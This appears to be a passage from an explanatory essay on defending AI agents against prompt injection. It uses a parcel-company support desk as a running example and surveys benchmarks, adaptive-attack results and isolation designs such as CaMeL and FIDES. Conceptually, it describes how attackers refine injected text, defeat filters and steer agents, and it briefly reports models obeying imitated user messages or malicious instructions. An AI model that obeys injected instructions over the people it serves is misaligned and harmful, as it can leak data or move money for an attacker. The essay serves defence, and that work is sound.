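Here *p* is the probability that the model in training gives to an answer after reading *s* and *d + x*, and *p₀* is the probability from a frozen copy made before training. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly the comparison counts. The two models are identical at the start, so both ratios are 1, their logarithms are 0 and the loss is −log 0.5, or about 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the good answer and halves that of the bad one, the bracket becomes log 4 and, with β set to 1, the loss falls to about 0.22. Training lowers the loss by making the good answer more probable relative to the bad one, and the comparison with the frozen copy discourages large changes in the model's earlier behaviour.

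The software can build these examples automatically by taking an instruction from one exercise and placing it in the data of another, so the method is cheap. Its weakness is in the average. Training lowers the loss over the injected instructions that the developers happened to generate, while a security boundary depends on the worst one:

```
what training lowers:      the average loss over the x in the training set
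what a boundary requires:  a low loss for the worst x an attacker could write
```

Nasr and colleagues make a similar point with evidence from image recognition, where researchers spent years training models to resist manipulated pictures. Training on a fixed set of attacks failed. Models became meaningfully resistant only when researchers searched for new attacks during training, and only to the kinds of attack they searched for.

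ASIDE, a method from Zverev and colleagues, goes further than StruQ and SecAlign by changing the model's architecture to rotate the embeddings of data. But the model still learns from examples how to treat the rotated embeddings.

### AgentDojo, the common test

Many researchers compare these methods on agents using AgentDojo, a benchmark that a group at ETH Zurich and Invariant Labs published in 2024. It simulates an office suite, a Slack workspace, a travel agency and a bank. Testers can insert attacks into the simulated emails, files and web pages. The first version had 97 user tasks, such as finding an appointment in a calendar or paying a bill, and paired them with attackers' goals to make 629 security tests.

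In AgentDojo, the agent carries out the user's task with real tool calls on simulated data. Ordinary code then checks the simulated accounts and messages to see whether the agent finished the task and whether it did what the attacker wanted. AgentDojo reports the share of tasks completed without an attack, the share completed during one, and the attack success rate. It includes the first two because an agent could get a perfect security score by refusing every request.

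AgentDojo comes with ready-made attack texts, and developers can also use it with new ones. Many papers used only the existing texts, and low attack success rates on those made the problem look nearly solved. Nasr and colleagues measured rates as low as 1% on them for agents with spotlighting or prompt sandwiching, and Meta SecAlign, a version of SecAlign designed for agents, had a published rate of 2%.

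### Attackers who adapt

*The Attacker Moves Second* tested 12 published defences under the usual security engineering assumptions that the attacker knows the design, revises attacks that fail and has plenty of computing power. The attacks came from automated searches and a contest with more than 500 participants. Attacks had originally been reported to succeed almost none of the time against most of the defences, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. The paper's 14 authors include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which would benefit from a defence that held.

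| Defence | Type | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Label | Over 95% |
| Prompt sandwiching | Repeated request | Over 95% |
| StruQ | Training | Every case tested |
| Meta SecAlign | Training | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Filter | Over 90% each |
| PIGuard | Filter | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Filter with a hidden test | Every case tested |
| MELON | Filter with a hidden test | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knew the design |

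The other two defences, RPO and Circuit Breakers, were meant to stop jailbreaks, and they did no better. Chawin Sitawarin, one of StruQ's inventors, helped break StruQ.

Human contestants did even better than the automated search. They found 265 successful attacks on spotlighting, 178 on prompt sandwiching and 69 on MELON. On a selected set of scenarios and defences, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the contestants as a group succeeded in every case. Tests that rely on automated attacks alone, including those that AI companies run on their own models, may therefore miss attacks that people would find.

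A rate of 96% in the table means that a persistent search nearly always found a text that worked, not that 96 of every 100 hostile emails would get through. Nasr and colleagues warn against using the figures to rank the defences, because they followed the original papers' test procedures, which differed. They also describe spotlighting as putting marks around trusted text, whereas Microsoft and Google mark the untrusted text. The result may therefore not apply equally to all forms of spotlighting, and I am least sure that it applies to encoding.

 

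The attackers also had an advantage over Marta because they could see the filters' confidence scores, while she would see only the bot's reply. But she could easily gain the same advantage, since anyone can download some of these filters and practise on a private copy.

### What current models resist

Since 2025 the makers of the leading models have done much of this work themselves, in training and in safeguards around their products, and their published results have improved quickly. *Prompt Injection Robustness* gives figures for three Claude models, and Wizwand's leaderboard *Indirect Prompt Injection on LivePI Total* gives results from May 2026 on another benchmark. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports the resistance that OpenAI announced for GPT-6 Sol on 7 October. The table shows Cross's figures converted to attack success rates.

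| Model | Test | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | OpenAI's direct attacks | 0.01% |
| GPT-6 Sol | OpenAI's indirect attacks | 2.87% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Operating a computer, one attempt | 0.43% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Browser, no added safeguards | 0.68% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a computer, one attempt | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Browser, no added safeguards | 80.41% |
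| Claude Opus 4.6 | Browser, with added safeguards | 7.43% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | LivePI | 10.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | LivePI | 29.6% |

Claude Opus 4.6 appears four times, with attack success rates from 7.43% to 80.41%, and it also resisted every attack in the constrained coding test that VentureBeat reported. A single row could therefore make the model look either safe or highly vulnerable. Rows can be soundly compared only where the test stayed the same, as it did when the success rate for attacks on a computer-operating agent fell about fortyfold between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. Safeguards also make a large difference, cutting successful attacks on Opus 4.6 by about 90% in the browser test.

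OpenAI's two figures cover direct and indirect attacks. In the direct tests, a user tries to override higher-priority instructions, which the instruction hierarchy trains a model to resist. In the indirect tests, the attack arrives through a tool. The indirect figure is the relevant one for Owen, and it is nearly 300 times the direct one. TechRepublic gives an indirect rate of 3.77% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, so the rate fell by about a quarter in two months if OpenAI kept its indirect tests the same. The direct attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol came from GPT-Red, an automated attacker that OpenAI trained through self-play.

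Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, the predecessor of Fable 5.2, explains why companies are difficult to compare even on an outside organisation's test. The security company Gray Swan built a benchmark with the British and American governments' AI institutes and several model developers. It has 37 scenarios in which an injection tries to cause irreversible harm, such as leaking private data, destroying files or moving money. Gray Swan took the 1,804 attacks from public contests, choosing ones that worked on several models. Fable 5.1 is Anthropic's most resistant model so far on this benchmark, and Anthropic had earlier reported that Mythos 5 had the lowest attack rate yet seen on a Gray Swan test.

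Gray Swan tested the Claude models with Anthropic's standard blocking classifiers but without safeguards specific to prompt injection. Anthropic understands that Gray Swan tested other companies' models through their public services, which may have included extra protection. When a classifier blocks a request to Fable 5.1, the older Claude Opus 4.8 can answer instead, so Fable 5.1's results partly reflect Opus 4.8's behaviour. Models that took part in the contests tend to do worse because contestants tailored their attacks to them. The benchmark replays a fixed collection of human-written attacks, so a good score is weak evidence that Fable 5.1 would resist new attacks written for it.

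Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every prompt injection test it includes. However, it also warns that Opus 5.5 is more likely than its predecessors to follow some malicious instructions.

The most useful evidence on Gemini 4 comes from PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach*, which uses long office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio and recommending trades. PromptArmor describes it as the only known benchmark with any successful attacks on Gemini 4 Carbon, though it has a commercial reason to advertise a hard test. If the claim is right, a company that looked only at the other benchmarks would have seen an attack success rate of zero for a model that attackers can still manipulate.

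### Whether a lower failure rate is enough

The computer-use figures support these defences. If attempts were independent, an attacker would need about six on average against Opus 4.6 and about 230 against Mythos Preview. Someone at the parcel company would probably notice 230 strange complaints. Most of the injected text that Google and Khodayari and colleagues found on public web pages was crude or copied from a template, which filters and training handle best. Nasr and colleagues themselves consider detectors useful for blocking unsophisticated attacks, since detectors are easy to add.

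Security engineers object that a boundary has to hold against someone who keeps trying, and an attacker can practise out of the target's sight. Marta could subscribe to the same assistant that Owen uses, test complaints on her own account and send the company only the one that worked, so the desk would see a single message. Anthropic gives the example of one email sent to a thousand inboxes. At an average success rate of 2.87%, it would compromise about 29 of them, but a text refined through practice may succeed in almost all of them.

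Adding a second layer of defence helps less than multiplying the layers' miss rates would suggest. Anthropic's products inspect tool results for injections before the model acts on them, and in Claude Code's default mode a second classifier blocks dangerous tool calls. Anthropic argues that an attack would have to defeat both independently. If each layer missed 5% of attacks and the misses were unrelated, only 0.25% would get through. But an attacker who knows about both layers will look for text that passes both, and Nasr and colleagues still got attacks past several detectors combined. Anthropic's second layer may work better than another text filter because it checks the action, which an attacker can't disguise as freely as the wording.

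The 2025 results are not a fair test of the models of late 2026, because Nasr and colleagues broke defences that researchers had mostly added to existing models, and the companies now train and test against stronger attacks. But in a recent experiment by Edelman and colleagues, Claude Opus 5 obeyed every imitated user message. Resistance to familiar attacks has improved a great deal, but nobody has measured well how much resistance to unfamiliar ones has improved.

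How far the parcel company should rely on these defences depends on how much harm one failure could do. If Owen's assistant occasionally writes a misleading summary, cutting the rate from 18% to under 1% prevents most of the trouble and justifies a few false alarms. But a 1% failure rate does not justify giving the assistant access to the whole customer list if a single injected instruction could make it send the list out.

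## Defences that limit what an injected instruction can do

No filter or training method guarantees that Owen's assistant will ignore an instruction from Marta, but the parcel company can arrange its software so that obeying her does little harm. David C recommends a rule from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. Under this rule, when a model processes text from a party, its privileges drop to that party's. A company that wouldn't let strangers use its refund tool therefore shouldn't give the tool to a model that reads strangers' emails.

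At the support desk, the rule splits the assistant into two components. The first reads customers' chats but can't issue refunds, change addresses or search other people's records. The second can do all of that but never reads the chats themselves. The first component can pass on only a parcel number and a type of complaint from a fixed list, and ordinary code rejects anything else. Marta can still inject an instruction that makes the first component report the wrong type of complaint, but she could get the same result by lying about her complaint.

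The customer bot should have Marta's privileges while it talks to her, so the application limits every lookup to her account. If the bot also reads other customers' old chats, it should have only the privileges that Marta and those customers all share. It could then answer questions but not issue even a small refund on Marta's account.

Narisetty and colleagues trace this kind of rule to the Biba model of 1977, in which a program that reads untrustworthy data loses the right to change trustworthy data. David C places it under secure design, one of four steps he aligns with ETSI TS 104 223, a European specification of baseline security requirements for AI systems. The others are training developers, making injection harder and monitoring the system. He wants designers to concentrate on safeguards that don't use a language model and that limit what the system can do.

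### How CaMeL fixes the plan first

A fixed list of complaint types suits a support desk, but Owen may want an assistant that handles requests outside that list. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025, keeps the same separation for more varied tasks. Girrens and Wang (2026) describe its main parts in *SPA*. Suppose Owen asks the assistant to send a summary of ticket 4417 to the depot.

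1. A "privileged" model receives Owen's request but not the ticket. It writes a short program:

```
ticket  = read_ticket(4417)
summary = quarantined_model("Summarise this complaint", ticket)
send_email(depot_address, summary)
```

2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It gives the ticket to a second, "quarantined" model that has no tools. This model may obey whatever Marta wrote, but it can only return text.
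3. Every value carries a label that records where it came from and who may read it. The label on the summary shows that it derives from Marta's ticket.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against a policy. For email, the policy might require that the address come from Owen or the staff directory, and that the recipient have permission to read everything in the message.

The privileged model never sees the ticket or the summary, so nothing in Marta's complaint can add a customer search to the program.

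This design is close to a parameterised query. The program corresponds to the SQL command, and the ticket fills a placeholder in it after the structure is complete. A program outside the model can therefore provide the separate place for data that the model itself lacks.

The contents of a placeholder can still be false. A database can look up a false surname without harm, but the quarantined model interprets the complaint and may write whatever Marta wants in the summary. The depot then receives a false account in an email from Owen. In Girrens and Wang's example, an agent correctly plans to pay an invoice but sends the money to an attacker, because the attacker wrote the account number on the invoice. If somebody has written a suitable policy for payments, it can catch this, since the label shows where the number came from. No label can show whether a summary is accurate, and Narisetty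 and colleagues note that CaMeL explicitly excludes such harms.

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025) reports that CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks using OpenAI's o3 model, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. None of the injections it was built to stop succeeded. CaMeL used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as the undefended agent, so each task cost nearly three times as much to run. CaMeL also needs people to write its policies, and *AutoDojo* (2026) leaves it out of one comparison because each set of tasks would have needed extensive policies.

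CaMeL also has leaks that its labels don't cover. Debenedetti and colleagues showed that an attacker could learn private information from the program's behaviour, such as whether it stopped with an error. CaMeL also treats the user's request as trusted. That is reasonable for Owen, unless he pastes a stranger's text into his request, but it doesn't work for the customer bot, where Marta writes the request herself.

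### Six design patterns

Some of the same researchers offer a wider choice of designs in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025). They describe six patterns based on the principle that once an agent has taken in untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any consequential action. They doubt that a general-purpose agent built on current models can offer reliable guarantees, so each pattern gives up some generality.

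| Pattern | How the parcel company might use it | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The bot picks from a fixed list, such as "send tracking link", and never reads the result | Any request the developers didn't foresee |
| Plan, then execute | The assistant lists its tool calls before it opens the ticket | Changing course after reading; the ticket can still alter what goes into a call |
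| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each ticket and answers only yes or no to "is this about damage?", and code counts the answers | Tasks that don't divide into separate documents |
| Dual LLM | A model with tools directs a model without tools, and handles its answers as sealed variables | Choosing the next step from what the text says |
| Code, then execute | The assistant writes a full program, as in CaMeL | The same, though the program can include branches planned in advance |
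| Context minimisation | The application deletes Marta's message once the bot has turned it into a database query, then has the bot write the reply | Replies that take account of how she put the question |

The action selector is the strictest of these defences because no outside data returns to the model. A fixed plan offers less protection than it seems to if its steps are powerful. In one case study, an assistant commits to using only commands that find and move files, but an injection can still make it find sensitive files and copy them to a public drive.

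Another case study is a furniture shop's support bot. A message that asks about both a sofa and something else can fool a model that checks whether each question is about furniture. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues prefer to match each message to a list of permitted requests, or to use context minimisation. They rate the risk from retrieved documents as low because they assume that the shop wrote the documents and that they include no product reviews. The parcel company can't assume this, because its index contains old customer chats.

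### Labels that allow more flexibility

CaMeL's plan can't depend on what the tools return. Microsoft's FIDES, also from 2025, relaxes this restriction. Its planning model works step by step and normally sees untrusted results only as variables with hidden contents. The model can read a variable's contents, but its whole context then counts as untrusted, and the software automatically applies the rule of dropping privileges by blocking any tool that requires a trusted context.

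The labels combine by simple rules. Anything derived from trusted and untrusted text is untrusted, and only people who could read all the sources may read the result. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* gives the example of Alex, who asks an agent to answer some emails. One is from Priya and previews the quarterly sales figures. Another is from Marco, who isn't allowed to see them yet. Once the agent has read both, the label on its reply is

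```
{Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}
```

so the agent can't send the reply to Marco without asking. If Priya had copied Marco into her email, the result would be {Alex, Marco} and the reply could go. There is no attacker in this example, and the check doesn't need one.

Products have begun to include such checks. In May 2026, Microsoft added FIDES to its Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents, and marked it experimental. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) describes a bot that sorts public problem reports, much like Cline's. If the model follows instructions in a hostile report, it can still open a private file, but the framework then blocks the public comment that would have revealed the file's contents. GitHub's command-line coding agent has a similar experimental feature, though it covers only some tools.

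The labels are a weak point. The framework treats output from unlabelled tools as trusted and public, so one forgotten label can remove the protection without warning, much as forgetting to parameterise one query can expose a database to SQL injection. GitHub's server also marks files and reports from private projects as trusted, which would be wrong at a company whose staff paste customers' complaints into private tickets.

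SPA extends the plan-first approach to stored text. Girrens and Wang describe an agent that saves an invoice on Monday and pays it on Tuesday. On Tuesday the planning model receives only the fact that an invoice exists, and the account number keeps the untrusted label it had on Monday. Saved chats and memories need labels that last in the same way. With the checks on, no attacks succeeded on AgentDojo, and 0.2% succeeded on a version with linked requests. But when there was no attack, the share of AgentDojo tasks completed fell from 53.0% to 29.0%, mostly because the checks rejected legitimate plans in which outside information led to an action.

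An agent that operates a computer through its screen is harder to fit into this scheme, because it normally looks at the screen before every click. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026), the planning model writes branches in advance for everything the agent might encounter, such as a cookie notice. The agent kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models. An attacker can't add a branch but can steer the agent into an existing one, for instance with an advertisement that looks like a cookie notice.

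### Testing on the assumption that the model fails

If a defence is supposed to work even when the model follows the attacker's instructions, a tester doesn't need to trick the model first. *Bounded Agents* (2026) describes such a test on AgentDojo. The test software inserted the attacker's tool call straight after the agent's first legitimate one, as if the model had been completely compromised. No data leaked in any of the four simulated workplaces. The result depends on the permissions around the model, so it should also hold for a model that is easier to trick but has the same permissions.

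An isolated agent also needs limits on which functions it can call. *Taming AI Agents with seL4* (2026) describes an agent running inside a compartment enforced by seL4, an operating system kernel. Moving the agent into the compartment barely changed its behaviour while it could still call every function. The kernel can limit the agent by withholding functions the task doesn't need.

Few researchers have tested these defences against attackers who adapt to them, although such attackers defeated most filters and training methods. Narisetty and colleagues ran this kind of test on Progent, which checks each tool call against rules. Ordinary code does the checking, but a language model writes the rules and can loosen them during a task, so the researchers aimed their attack at that model. They used a small open model in three of AgentDojo's environments. Progent cut the average attack success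 rate from 25.8% to 4.2%, and the adapted attack succeeded only 2.6% of the time.

This evidence is encouraging but limited, because the researchers used one attack template and suspect that disguising the instruction as harmless made the agent less likely to follow it. The defence also reduced the share of tasks the agent completed during attacks from 45.2% to 27.1%, and it required about 15 times as many model calls.

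Google's Chrome browser uses a looser version of the idea. Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, describes a "critic" model, partly inspired by CaMeL, that approves or vetoes each action the browsing agent proposes. The critic receives a description of the action but not the web page, so a page can't feed it text directly. Berschadski (2026), in *Future Mode Part 2*, lists the critic among the protections for Chrome's auto browse feature. Unlike CaMeL's interpreter, the critic is a model and can make mistakes when evaluating an action. Chrome also restricts the agent to sites related to the task. The full design separates sites the agent may only read from those where it may click and type, but Parker writes that the first version tracked only the sites where it may click and type.

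### Asking the user

Many agents ask a person for approval before doing anything consequential. This works if the person reads the request. Anthropic found that Claude Code users approved about 93% of its permission requests. Most of the requests were presumably fine, so the approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, but Anthropic also found that people paid less attention to each request as they saw more.

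Asking users for permission less often should therefore make each request more useful. In Anthropic's internal use, permission requests fell by 84% when Claude Code ran inside a sandbox, a restricted environment within which it could work freely.

Labels can further reduce the number of approvals. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, most of whom work at Microsoft, tested this on AgentDojo with OpenAI's o3-mini in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026). Their agent, Prudentia, builds on FIDES and plans around the policies, which it receives in advance. The table counts approvals on the tasks each agent completed.

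| Agent | Tasks completed with no approval | Total approvals |
|---|---|---|
| Asks before every consequential action | 24.3% | 48.2 |
| The same agent, asking only when a label check fails | 35.5% | 32.4 |
| FIDES | 50.1% | 18.8 |
| Prudentia | 59.1% | 16–17 |

Prudentia can also ask the user to vouch for a piece of text instead of approving each action that follows from it. If a trusted colleague emails a list of ten jobs, the user vouches for the email once and the agent does all ten. This saves nine interruptions, but it makes a mistake more harmful, because vouching for the email also approves any instruction hidden in it.

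The study assumes that people would stop any malicious action they were asked about, which the evidence on fatigue makes doubtful. An attacker may also influence the wording of the question. Kolluri and colleagues suggest showing where the data came from, because an attacker can't change the labels. A useful request would show Owen the refund amount, the account it goes to, and that the account number came from the customer's message. "Approve refund?" under a summary written by the model is much less useful, since Marta may have influenced the summary. Even a careful reader can miss data hidden in characters that don't appear on the screen.

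### Limiting outgoing connections

An agent that has read private data can't send it to an attacker if the software around it blocks every route out. InfoQ (2026) reports that Claude Code's sandbox denies network access by default and lets the agent write only inside its workspace. In a May post, Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's point that credentials that never enter a sandbox can't leak from it. The parcel company can apply this by keeping its payment key in the refund service, so that the assistant sends requests to that service without ever holding the key.

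Some agents need web access. Chrome's agent can open an address written by the model only if that address is already known and public, which prevents the model from adding private data to a new one. Rovo's page-reading tool lacked such a check. Microsoft's label system treats a link to any site not on an approved list as a public channel, so private data can't go into it.

A list of approved sites fails if one of them forwards data elsewhere, as happened with EchoLeak. A network block also doesn't cover the application's own tools. If Owen's assistant writes another customer's address in a reply to Marta, the data stays in the company's ticketing system, where Marta reads it. The company also needs a policy on the reply tool that checks whether Marta may see what the reply contains.

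### Keeping logs, and reading them safely

David C advises companies to record enough to recognise suspicious activity, possibly including all of the model's inputs, outputs and tool calls. He expects attackers to need several attempts, so failed tool calls may give an early warning. This doesn't help against an attacker who practises somewhere other than the company's own bot first.

A full log also stores Marta's exact words, so it contains untrusted text, like the log that misled Google's cloud assistant. If the parcel company uses a model to look for attacks in its logs, that model reads more hostile text than any other in the company. Its only tool should be one that raises alerts. It shouldn't be able to close them, because an injection might make it dismiss a real attack. When staff open the log in a browser, it needs the same output encoding as any other transcript.

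Alerts are more reliable when they depend on facts the application itself records, such as which tool the model requested, for which account, and whether a policy blocked it. Ordinary code can count blocked refund requests per ticket without interpreting Marta's sentences. Microsoft's framework already records the labels and the policy decision for each call. Investigators still need the full text to work out what happened.

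### Do strict designs leave a useful agent?

People want agents for their ability to deal with the unexpected, which agents lose if their plan is fixed in advance. In *AgentDyn*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) argue that this drawback is hard to see in AgentDojo results, because only six of the benchmark's 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan. They built 60 tasks that all require such a change, and each includes a helpful instruction from outside, such as a checkout page that tells the customer to log in first. The table shows results for agents running on GPT-4o.

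| Defence | Tasks completed without an attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.33% | 37.80% |
| Spotlighting | 55.00% | 27.61% |
| Progent | 6.67% | 1.69% |
| DRIFT, which adjusts its plan as it goes | 30.00% | 0.83% |
| CaMeL | 0% | 0% |

CaMeL completed no tasks with any of the four models in the main comparison, so its zero in the last column is weak evidence of security. Li and colleagues consider it more practical to train a model to resist injection. Meta SecAlign, which runs on a different model, completed 55% of the tasks with an attack success rate of about 9%. But Li and colleagues tested it with a standard attack, and it had already failed against adaptive attacks.

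The zero was measured on tasks chosen because they need replanning, which many jobs don't. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think a fixed plan would restrict an email and calendar assistant only a little, since strangers' messages should seldom decide which actions it takes. A parcel-tracking bot is even more predictable. Li and colleagues also told their agents not to ask for confirmation, so the agents couldn't use the usual fallback when a check fails.

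Kolluri and colleagues object that such comparisons favour the undefended agent. Researchers usually count only the tasks that a strict agent finishes alone, but count everything an ordinary agent can finish if nobody has to approve its actions. In a real company, the ordinary agent would ask for approval too. By their measure, label checks let the agent do more of its work unattended. On browser tasks that included attacks, using GPT-4o on a simulated GitLab site, their agent completed 75.0% of the tasks, compared with 64.6% for an unprotected agent, because injected text no longer distracted it. These tasks were simple, such as posting a comment, and didn't depend on anything a stranger had written.

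The hard cases are tasks in which the assistant's action has to depend on a stranger's text. Narisetty and colleagues call these the deepest open problem for this approach, and they are common at a support desk, because every complaint is a request. The assistant can handle many of them with Marta's own permissions. For example, it can change her delivery address when she asks, as she could on the website. Marta cannot approve a large refund herself, so Owen has to decide, and he should check the order and tracking records before he relies on the assistant's summary.
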